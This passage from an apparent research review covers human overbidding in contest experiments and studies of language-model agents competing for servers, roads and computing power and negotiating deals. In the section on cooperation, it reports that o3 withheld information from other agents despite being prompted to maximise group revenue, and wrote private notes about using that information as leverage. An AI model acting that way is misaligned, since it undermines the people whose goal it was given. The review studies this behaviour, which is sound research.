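Sheremeta uses the same argument to explain the two studies in the survey that found no significant overbidding, both of which had low bid limits. It fits the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues well. Subjects could bid at most 20 for a prize of 72, so random bids would average 10. The equilibrium was 13.5, and subjects bid an average of 9.4. In Shogren and Baik's experiment, the limit was 24, so random bids would average 12, but subjects bid an average of 8.11, close to the equilibrium of 8. A more likely reason for this result is that Shogren and Baik gave subjects a table showing the expected payoff of every combination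 of bids, although subjects also faced the same opponent throughout and could have learned to hold back.

Without such a table, the contest is hard to learn from. Subjects find out only whether they won, and a bad bid often wins. A mistake also costs the player who makes it little. If four players compete for 100 and three bid the equilibrium amount of 18.75, doubling that bid lowers the fourth player's expected gain only from 6.25 to 2.5. It lowers each rival's expected gain by 5. The player who makes the mistake bears only a fifth of the total cost and so has only a weak incentive to correct it.

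In most repeated experiments, average bids fall with practice but stay above the equilibrium. Bids also come closer to the equilibrium when subjects split the prize in proportion to their bids instead of drawing a winner, which lets them see in each round what a bid is worth. But sharing the prize also removes the chance to win outright, so this result doesn't show whether people overbid by mistake or because they like winning. Some people seem to learn the wrong lesson from lucky wins, since several studies found that subjects who had just won bid more in the next round.

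Misjudging the rival does not explain overbidding well, because a player in a two-person contest should never bid more than a quarter of the prize, whatever the rival bids. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, Sheremeta (2016) asked subjects to guess their rival's bid and found that 91 percent had bid more than the best response to their own guess. Subjects also tended to bid more when they expected their rival to bid more, even though the best response to a rival who bids above the equilibrium is to bid less.

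### The joy of winning

Some people may overspend because they like to win. If winning is worth an extra w to everyone, they compete as if the prize were V + w, and the equilibrium bid rises to (n − 1)(V + w)/n².

An experimenter can measure this by offering a prize worth nothing. After 30 rounds of a contest for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked subjects to bid once more for a prize of zero, and told them they would have to pay their bids and would get no money for winning. More than 40 percent still bid something. Those who bid more for the zero prize had also tended to bid more for the prize of 120, with a correlation of 0.31. Several other studies found the same result, including Sheremeta's 2016 experiment, in which 46.7 percent of subjects bid for a prize of zero.

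Not all of these bids reflect the joy of winning. Some subjects may have thought that the experimenter wanted them to bid, and others were probably confused. In the 2016 experiment, people who understood the rules less well bid more for the prize worth nothing, although the relationship was weak.

Another approach is to calculate how much joy of winning would explain the bids, as *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) does for three players competing for a prize of 240. Their bids averaged 79.94 over the last five rounds, so together they spent almost the whole prize. For those bids to be an equilibrium, the players would have to value winning at 120 on top of the prize money, or half the prize again.

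By the same calculation, the joy of winning the prize of 1,000 in the experiment by Lim and colleagues would have to be worth 300 against one rival, about 610 against three and about 2,300 against eight. Beating eight people may well be more satisfying than beating one, but it is unlikely to be worth more than twice the prize. A constant joy of winning cannot explain these bids, whereas noise at least predicts the right pattern.

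Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, looked for bidders' motives in the messages they wrote. In the experiment, 188 students bid for a prize of 8 tokens, first alone and then in teams of two. The equilibrium bid was 2 tokens. Before each team bid, the partners sent each other a suggested amount and their reasons for it. Students whose messages stressed winning and ignored the cost had bid about 1.9 tokens more than others in the individual contest, even after the researchers controlled for how much they bid for a prize worth nothing. This kind of message was the strongest of the consistent predictors.

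Few students stressed winning, however. Two assistants classified the 188 messages, and one put 22 in this category while the other put 29. The average individual bid was 4.01 tokens, about 2 above the equilibrium. Even on the higher count, the students who stressed winning account for only about 0.3 of that excess. Far more students weighed costs against benefits in their messages. Most of them apparently tried to make a sensible trade-off and got it wrong, unless their messages hid their real motives.

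### Rivalry over relative payoff

A related motive is the wish to do better than others. If players value their own payoff minus r times their rival's, winning benefits them twice, because they get the prize and the rival does not. In a two-player contest, each player's equilibrium bid becomes (1 + r)V/4. At r = 1, each player cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth.

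Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 percent of subjects in their experiment cared about being ahead of others in this way and that 51 percent valued winning itself. In a separate part of Sheremeta's 2016 experiment, subjects chose between $3 for each of two people and various unequal splits. Those who gave up part of the total to be ahead, or to avoid falling behind, also bid more in the contest, but the correlation was only 0.19.

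In *Rent-seeking and competitive preferences* (Cox, 2017), some subjects bid against another person and others against a computerised player, whose earnings they had no reason to envy. Average bids did not differ between the two groups. Unless people resent losing to a machine as much as losing to a person, rivalry over payoffs cannot be the main reason for overspending. However, impulsive and reflective subjects reacted differently to the computerised opponent.

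### Impulsiveness

When Sheremeta presented the two-player contest for $100 at universities and asked the audience what they would bid, full-time faculty very often answered $50. That is twice the equilibrium bid of $25, though half the prize seems a natural choice. If both players bid $50, together they spend the full value of the prize. The faculty presumably could have worked out the equilibrium, so overbidding may depend less on people's ability than on whether they stop to use it.

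The 2016 experiment tested this idea along with the other explanations. It had eight parts and 184 students, who bid against each other in pairs for $8. The average bid was $3.62, and the average gain was $0.38 instead of the $2 expected in equilibrium. One part was the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, students are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and must find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents instead of the correct 5.

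Students who got no question right bid $4.38 on average, and those who got all three right bid $2.56. Two students from the first group would together spend slightly more than the prize, while two from the second would spend 64 percent of it. When Sheremeta put all the measures into one regression, only the reflection score and the belief about the opponent's bid remained significant, while the measures of understanding, the taste for winning and competitiveness did not. The score on a longer mathematics test was not significant either, which is why Sheremeta attributes the effect to impulsiveness more than to a lack of ability.

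That distinction is not entirely clear, because the three reflection questions are also small mathematics problems and scores on the two tests were correlated. Bruner and colleagues also found that more reflective students bid less when bidding alone, but they found no significant link for the bids students suggested to a partner. Students had to write down a reason for their suggested bids, yet these averaged 3.97 tokens, about the same as the 4.01 for individual bids. If overbidding came only from answering too quickly, writing an explanation should have reduced it, although most students probably stayed close to the bid they had already made.

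The advantage of reflective people may also depend on the setting. In *Contests with money and time*, groups bid money in one all-pay auction and time in another, where losers had to stay in the laboratory for as long as they had bid. Subjects overbid and lost on average in both. Those with higher reflection scores made better decisions with money, but not with time.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence lowers spending between two equal agents but can raise it in larger groups, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model gives the size of the effect. If each of n agents believes that its effort counts λ times as much as it really does, each spends

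λ(n − 1)V/(λ + n − 1)².

With two agents and a prize of 100, each agent spends 25 when λ = 1 but 18.75 when λ = 3, because agents who think they are already well ahead see little point in bidding more. With nine agents, increasing λ from 1 to 2 raises each agent's spending from 9.9 to 16 and the total from 89 to 144. Each agent then thinks it has a decent chance of winning, though it still expects to be more likely to lose, and it overestimates the value of an extra unit of effort.

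The formula never gives more than a quarter of the prize per agent, whatever λ and n are. Average bids in the experiment by Lim and colleagues were 30 to 33 percent of the prize, so overconfidence of this kind cannot explain them by itself, even in the large groups where it raises spending.

Overconfidence may matter more outside the laboratory, where people decide whether to compete at all. In the model, more overconfidence always increases the number of entrants. A large enough group of overconfident agents can also drive out the rational ones, who should stay out once the others are spending more than the prize is worth.

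### What better reasoning would change

The laboratory evidence supports error more strongly than any other single explanation for overspending, and impulsiveness seems to be one source of that error. A taste for winning probably increases some people's overspending too. Error and a taste for winning have different implications for agents that reason better.

If overspending is a mistake, better reasoning should reduce it. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, perfect reasoning by everyone would cut spending by 23 percent with two players and by 70 percent with nine. But nine players would still waste 89 percent of the prize's value, because players who reason perfectly have no reason to spend less than the equilibrium amount.

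A single good reasoner among ordinary people would bid much less. Against the average bids in that experiment, its best bid is about 245 with one rival and only 46 with three. With eight rivals it should bid nothing, because together they spend 2,608 on a prize of 1,000. The first capable agents to enter a contest full of overspenders may therefore reduce waste by more than their numbers would suggest, if they care only about the money.

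Some human errors and biases reduce spending. The subjects in the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues bid less than the equilibrium, and their dissipation ratio was 0.52. Rational players would have raised it to 0.75. Loss aversion also lowers bids, so an agent without it would bid more. If two players weigh a loss twice as heavily as a gain, each bids 20 instead of 25 for a prize of 100. Sheremeta classified almost all the students in the 2016 experiment as loss-averse, and those with a stronger aversion bid somewhat less.

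If people overspend because they enjoy winning, better reasoning may not reduce the overspending. Nine perfect reasoners who each value winning at half the prize, in addition to the prize itself, will together spend 133 on a prize of 100, and each will be choosing what is best given its preferences. Whether all of that spending is waste depends on whether the winner's enjoyment counts as part of the surplus.

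These findings are hard to apply to AI agents. Most of the evidence on reasoning compares students who differ in many ways besides their test scores. An experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang comes closer to changing the quality of the decision itself, by having two people discuss and choose a bid together. These pairs bid 25 percent less than individuals did, but still well above the equilibrium. AI agents' errors could also vary less than people's, because agents that run on the same model may all make the same error.

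People's motives are even less likely to carry over to AI agents. An AI agent's interest in winning depends on its training and instructions, and an agent that developers rewarded for winning often could behave like a person who strongly wants to win. It would also usually be spending someone else's money. Price and Sheremeta found that people bid less when they had earned the money than when the experimenter had given it to them, but nobody knows whether AI agents have a similar tendency.

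*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies that put language models and people in the same strategic games, but none of them covered lottery contests or all-pay auctions. In the games they did cover, the models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. These tendencies would lead to different results in a contest, where nine agents that play the equilibrium waste 89 percent of the prize, while nine that cooperate could waste almost none of it.

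## AI agents competing for a limited shared resource

Researchers have begun to test what happens when AI agents draw on the same server, charging point or network link, and whether agents that predict or reason better also share it better. Most of the experiments use a congestion game, in which a choice gets worse as more agents make it. These games resemble contests because each agent that joins in harms the others. But the agents usually make a yes-or-no choice and cannot improve their chances by putting in more effort, so the waste consists of overloads and unused capacity rather than escalating effort.

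The best-known example of competition for a limited shared resource is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. People decide separately whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. If they all expect it to be empty, they all go, and it is crowded. People often cope well with such problems. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose whether to enter a market with limited room, and total entry settled near capacity even though individual choices were hard to predict.

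### Seven small models and one resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) gave a similar problem to seven agents that run on small language models. In each round, every agent either requests one unit of a resource or holds back. The resource can serve C requests, with C between 1 and 6. If at most C agents make requests, each of them wins a point and each of the others loses one. If more than C do, the system overloads and the payoffs reverse.

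Each agent's language model reads recent demand as a string of digits and gives a probability for every possible next digit. A program outside the agent adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, f, is the model's forecast of the chance that demand will fit. The agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it requests a unit with probability

p · f + (1 − p)(1 − f).

A "follower" with p = 1 requests with probability f, so it usually requests when its model predicts room. An "anti-follower" with p = 0 does the opposite, and an agent with p = 0.5 requests with probability 0.5 regardless of the forecast.

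Johnson compares five levels of sophistication, where N is the number of agents.

| Level | Language models | How agents decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Each requests with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical | Dispositions adapt to results |
| 3 | Different | Every agent follows its own model's forecast (p = 1) |
| 4 | Different | Dispositions adapt to results |
| 5 | Different | Dispositions adapt, and agents sense others and form groups |

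When C is below 4, level 1 overloads least and level 2 most, and levels 4 and 5 also overload often. When C is 4 or higher, levels 4 and 5 do best. The curves cross near C/N = 0.5, and Johnson found the crossover again with 11 and 15 agents.

At level 5, the agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group. At most three or four agents then move together, so demand varies less than if all seven did. At C = 2, grouping lowers the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4. When the resource is plentiful, grouping makes overloads slightly more common.

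When only one unit of the resource is available (C = 1), the level 5 system overloads in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet its followers win 84.2 percent of theirs. Johnson likens this to *Lord of the Flies*, in which a few individuals do well as the group falls apart. However, the followers win mostly by holding back while the anti-followers overload the system, so most of their wins bring them none of the resource. A request succeeds only if no other agent makes one, which can happen in at most 8.5 percent of rounds at level 5. At level 1, exactly one agent makes a request in 40 percent of rounds.

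### Where the crossover comes from

Johnson concludes that whether more sophisticated agents help depends on C/N, the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. A city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should therefore run the same cheap software in every vehicle, but if it had five stations, it should pay for diverse models that learn.

This conclusion depends heavily on how Johnson built each level. The level 1 agents request with probability C/N, so their designer has already used the capacity to set their behaviour. The other agents are never told the capacity. It reaches them only indirectly, through the forecast and, where dispositions adapt, through the points they win or lose. At levels 4 and 5 the forecast largely cancels out, at least to begin with. The starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If the models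 all make the same forecast f, the average probability of a request is

0.5 · f + 0.5 · (1 − f) = 0.5,

whatever f is. Expected demand therefore starts at 3.5 units whether the resource can serve one agent or six. Adapting to results could move the average, but the typical level 5 split into three followers, three anti-followers and a loner with p near 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

Seven agents that each flipped a fair coin would also demand 3.5 units on average. The table gives the chance of an overload when seven independent agents use either the level 1 rule or a fair coin.

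| Capacity | Request with probability C/7 | Request with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, as Johnson's populations do, and the fair coins' 94 percent at C = 1 is close to the 91.5 percent Johnson measured. The crossover therefore doesn't require intelligence. It appears whenever demand stays near half the population, which overloads a small resource but not a large one. Much of a large resource's capacity also goes unused, and a count of overloads doesn't include this waste.

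With two charging stations for seven cars, simple software would do well only if someone programmed each car to request a place with probability 2/7. A sophisticated agent following the same instruction would do equally well. Even selfish agents would overload the system much less if they knew the capacity, C. When C = 1, in the equilibrium where all seven randomise in the same way, each requests a place 18 percent of the time and the system overloads in 37 percent of rounds.

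The models are also very weak by current standards. They come from the GPT-2 (2019), OPT and Pythia families and have 124 to 410 million parameters. They only continue a sequence of numbers and do not reason about other agents. Johnson argues that small models are realistic for devices that have to work without a reliable connection. But levels 3, 4 and 5 all use the same models, so comparing them can show the effect of the population's design, but not that a more intelligent model does worse.

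### Larger commercial models

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), a companion study, addresses that question more directly. It used the same payoffs with three or four agents and told each one the number of agents (N), the capacity (C) and recent demand. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents that each requested the resource with probability C/N would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

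That baseline is demanding because it describes what is good for the system, while the prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. If all four agents request half the time, an agent that requests wins when at most one of the other three also requests, which happens 50 percent of the time. An agent that holds back wins only when all three others request, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. Each agent would therefore gain by requesting more often. In the equilibrium where all four use the same probability, each requests about 65 percent of the time and the system overloads in 57 percent of rounds.

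The smaller models were thus close to what selfish and rational agents would do, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it. (The game also has unequal equilibria. If the same two agents always request, the system never overloads, and if the same three do, it always does.)

It is uncertain whether the models' size caused the difference. Across 43 runs, Mori and Johnson varied the number of agents, the capacity, the models' size and assigned personalities, and the source of randomness, and they warn that these changes may confound the comparison. They give no confidence intervals for the two rates.

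Another of Mori and Johnson's results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 percent overload rate. They sorted the agents into three types by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents in the experiments with four large models fell into a type whose members added to an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. But an overload requires at least three requests, so if the system overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds, its agents must add to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average. Unless the two figures come from different runs, one of them must be wrong.

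The personality described in the prompt affected the overload rate more than model size did. With three large models and a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, compared with 70 percent for contrarians, 81 percent for agents told that patterns repeat, and 89 percent for optimists. The equilibrium rate is 50 percent. Changing two sentences in the prompt shifted the overload rate by up to 64 percentage points, compared with a 19-point difference between small and large models.

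### Agents that choose alike

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning. If each of N agents requests with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 50 agents, a correlation of 0.1 between their choices makes the variance of total demand 5.9 times as large as it would be if they chose independently. Demand in a given round can then often be far above or below capacity, even if average demand matches capacity exactly.

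Correlated choices probably matter in large populations, but they cannot fully explain the paper's result. If four agents overload a capacity of two in 72.5 percent of rounds, they must average at least about 2.2 requests per round, which exceeds the capacity whether or not their choices are correlated. In the runs with a single personality, the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. Agents that request equally often can cause frequent overloads without correlated choices. For example, three independent agents that each request 80 percent of the time will overload a capacity of one in about 90 percent of rounds.

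The clearest evidence that similarity causes waste comes from experiments that changed what agents saw but kept the game the same. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 60 minutes if they split evenly and close to 100 if they all chose the same road. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, nearly all the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

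With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, so the agents were not in equilibrium. The crowding still lasted for all 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split, and their trips averaged 62 minutes. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, while almost all the AI agents avoided it.

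Giving the warning to only some agents reduced congestion. In groups of 20 where agents without the warning saw the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when five did, and 95 when all 20 did. The same message can reduce waste when it makes agents behave differently from one another, but increase it when they all react the same way.

### Capacity that nobody uses

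Agents that make similar choices can also leave part of a resource idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. Server B worked throughout.

At first, the agents weren't told that server A could recover. In one version with 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna, they missed 61 percent of their deadlines. They missed only 7 percent after the researchers added 69 words explaining that the server could recover, without saying when.

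Information helped the agents much less in dividing up the work. In a later test, nine jobs remained and there was time for one more attempt each. Server A could complete six jobs and B two, so coordinated agents could have completed eight. The agents learned that a request to A had just succeeded. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent nearly every job to A, so they completed about six and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to B and completed 4.9 on average.

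Every agent that chose A was acting on correct evidence, but the result was worse than selfish play would produce. If the other eight agents all choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B. In the symmetric equilibrium, selfish agents that knew both capacities and the number of jobs would choose A 81 percent of the time and together complete 7.3 jobs on average. Missing information about rivals was not the main obstacle. When the researchers told Haiku and Luna that nine agents were active, Haiku still always chose A. Luna chose A more often with one layout of the report and less often with another.

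The researchers then gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in another, each received a different one. The two conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently.

| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
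| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when group members shared a number and in 158 when they did not. Its agents were also equally capable and had the same kind of information in both conditions, so the extra two jobs came from making the members of each group less alike. The remedy did not work for Haiku, which still always chose A, or for Luna, which hardly changed.

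Crowding is wasteful when the agents send one server more jobs than it can complete before the deadline while the other has room. Haiku and Luna lost nothing by sending everything to A when only six jobs remained, or when the agents had another round to try again.

### Requests that can grow

An experiment on computing power comes closer to a contest, because agents choose how much to ask for. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each may ask for between 2 and 8 units. If the total requested, X, is at most 20, every agent gets what it asked for. If X is higher, the server multiplies every request by (20/X)², so it delivers only 400/X units in total.

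If every agent asks for 4 units, each receives 4. If one then raises its request to 8, it receives 5.6 and each of the others receives 2.8. An agent that wants as much computing power as possible should always ask for 8, whatever the others do, as long as no fee or limit discourages it. When all five do so, they ask for 40 units in total and receive 2 each, so half of the server's capacity is lost. Two equal agents in a lottery contest also use up half of the prize, but here the requests are free and the loss comes from the shrinking supply.

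Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first told agents to put their own results first, the second told them to put avoiding overload first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third reduced the losses, but none eliminated them, even though the agents received a report on requests and reductions after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to others to cut back. The test was small, with five rounds per run and three repetitions.

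The agents that put their own results first could waste capacity without being mistaken about anything. Better reasoning would only have made them more consistent in asking for 8. But when the prompt put avoiding overload first, the agents fell short of that goal, so selfish incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether better reasoning helps

Experiments that vary reasoning more directly give mixed results. When Ezaki and colleagues turned on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini, trips under the warning fell from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road when they reasoned at the default setting, even without the warning, and their trips took about 90 minutes. Predicting what others will do does not help much if all the agents reason the same way. With reasoning turned off, the Luna agents did not get stuck like this.

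More capable models do better with a single rival. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games against copies of themselves. One game rewarded the two players for choosing different actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the Nash equilibrium, while several smaller models often made the same choice and came close to the worst possible result. Two agents with the same input could not reliably choose differently, so the two stronger models probably used the labels Player 1 and Player 2 to do so. Among the smaller models, size did not predict success, and most of them also did worse than equilibrium in a congestion game with four to six agents. The researchers left the two strongest models out of that test because of cost.

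Agents that reason alike have less trouble when they should all do the same thing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a shared pool of money that grows back if no agent takes more than its share. When the agents were equal, the models that were best at working out a sustainable amount kept the pool going for all 12 rounds. This is only weak evidence for the pattern, since only one model failed.

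Giving agents more information doesn't reliably help either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a version of the El Farol problem with ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The more the agents could see of one another's past choices, the worse the group tended to do. Facts about the resource, such as its capacity or possible recovery, seem more useful than facts about rivals, which similar agents are likely to interpret in the same way.

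The experiments do not support a general rule that smarter agents waste more. When agents need to spread out, similarity among them is the best-supported cause of waste. The agents' lack of information about capacity explains much of the failure in Johnson's main study. In the contest over computing power, the incentives alone would cause waste even among well-informed agents.

Similarity among agents also affects who does worse. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 AI agents and 5 people on the same two roads, the agents crowded together and the people learned to take the other road. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. An agent that can predict the crowd can also take the emptier road, but it loses this advantage once enough of the other agents run on the same model and make the same prediction.

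## Language models in auctions and negotiations

In a negotiation or an auction, much of what one agent loses goes to another, whereas nobody gets the capacity lost when AI agents overload a server. Value disappears only if the agents miss a worthwhile deal, agree on the wrong quantity, take too long, or let the prize go to someone who values it less. In this section, capability means a model's general ability, which researchers judge by public rankings or by whether the developer sells the model as its best or as a cheaper version.

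Stronger models seem to waste less value in negotiations. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which the agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or jointly chose which projects to fund. They ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. As capability rose, the agents together obtained more of the available value, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones.

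Suppose a deal could be worth up to 100. Two weak agents reach a deal worth 80 and take 40 each. When a strong agent negotiates with a weak one, they reach a deal worth 90 and the strong agent takes 60. The weak agent gets 30 instead of 40, but the waste falls from 20 to 10. The strong agent gets 20 more than a weak agent would have in its place, 10 from the better deal and 10 at the other agent's expense. That transfer may be unfair, but it doesn't add to the waste.

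A Princeton thesis also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) found that the more the agents' goals conflicted, the less total value they obtained. Under strong conflict, results no longer rose steadily with capability. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help either, so an owner who pays for longer reasoning in a negotiation may get nothing for it. The thesis and the later paper differ on how well treaty bargaining protects weak agents. The thesis found some of the strongest signs of exploitation there, while Zhang and colleagues found that it held up better under gaps in capability than the other two games.

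### How a negotiation loses value

A supply-chain experiment shows more exactly where value goes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity q and a total payment T, for up to ten rounds. If D is demand and E[·] an average over its possible values, their profits are

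buyer: 60 · E[min(D, q)] − T,

seller: T − 30q.

Adding the two profits gives 60 · E[min(D, q)] − 30q, because the payment T cancels out. A buyer that haggles the payment down by 100 therefore gains 100 at the seller's expense, but a mistake about quantity can reduce the total. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, as in the experiment, an order of 80 creates a surplus of about 2,160. An order of 40 creates only 1,200, so the buyer and seller together lose about 960.

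Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the baseline models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows results for models negotiating with copies of themselves.

| Models | Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus, counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
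| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% |

Without the cost of delay, capability accounts for about 66 percent of the variation in efficiency that the study's factors explain. Most of the difference comes from two older models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4o mini obtained 84.6 percent of the possible surplus and Qwen2.5-14B obtained 89.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that can reason, obtained 98.7 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.2. The pattern looks more like a threshold that most recent models have passed than a steady rise in efficiency with capability.

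The flagships take longer to agree, so counting delay removes their advantage. How much they lose depends on how fast the researchers made profits shrink. In some conditions, one side's profit lost 60 percent of its value with every extra round, although the agents exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test. The flagships would still create more value than the baseline models, at the average numbers of rounds in the table, if each round reduced the surplus by less than about 15 percent. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer.

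The baseline models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the mid-tier models and none for the flagships. Such contracts are a serious failure for a firm, but they are not necessarily waste, because if the buyer pays too much, the seller gains whatever the buyer loses.

### Who gets the surplus

Capability had much less influence on how the agents divided the surplus. What mattered most was patience, which Liang and Xu wrote into the prompts as a discount factor δ, the fraction of its value that a profit keeps if agreement takes one more round. In the standard theory, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

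(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ the other side's. If both are 0.9, the first side gets 53 percent. If the other side's falls to 0.4, it gets 94 percent. In the experiment, patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split. Capability, the level of demand and the order of offers together accounted for the other 10 percent.

Among models from the same developer, the stronger one still gets more. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent of the surplus and a GPT-5 mini buyer got 35.2 percent. This pattern does not hold across developers. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller against the other two flagships, even though it was about as good as they were at finding efficient deals. Zhang and colleagues compared many more models and found that the stronger side generally has an advantage. The most likely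 explanation is that capability helps an agent take more, but a developer's training can outweigh that effect.

Extraction transfers value from one party to another, but competing to extract more can use up real resources. A buyer that pays for GPT-5.2 only to gain those 2.7 percentage points is like the two consulting firms, which bought tools that left neither firm ahead once both had them.

A firm could similarly tell its agent to act more patiently than the firm's own delay costs justify, and it should get a larger share if the other side believes the act. If both firms do this, the advantages largely cancel, but the negotiations may last longer. The models took an average of 3.39 rounds when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4.

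Firms that still use human negotiators face the same pressure to keep up. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course.

### When helping is free

An agent that finds a better deal usually profits from it, but capability seems to help the group less when an agent gains nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and prompted each to maximise the whole group's revenue. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

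A simple program that asked for every missing piece and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many, OpenAI's o3-mini 50 percent, and o3, a more capable model from the same company, only 17 percent. The whole shortfall is waste, because no agent earns revenue from an unfinished task.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. Either a program sent the requests and the models only had to answer them, or the program answered and the models had to ask for information and submit the finished tasks.

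| Model | Normal play | Program sends the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini did badly in every condition, so it had trouble with the task itself. But o3 did very well once it no longer had to answer requests, which suggests that it could do the task but had been withholding information. Models that performed badly also wrote private notes about holding information back or using it as leverage.

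The evidence that o3-mini decided not to help is weaker. It answered 95 percent of requests in normal play, but its output fell by two-thirds when the program sent the requests. The program asked every holder for every missing piece, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages.

Across the eight models in the experiment, the correlation between capability and tasks completed was only 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models, so the experiment does not show that more capable models generally cooperate less. The difference between o3 and o3-mini does show that a more capable model can do worse, even when cooperation requires no sacrifice. A small bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that had withheld information. This fits the negotiation results, where creating more value also benefits the agent that creates it.

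### Escalation of commitment

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a contest with several rounds, it would keep an agent spending after its chances of winning had become poor.

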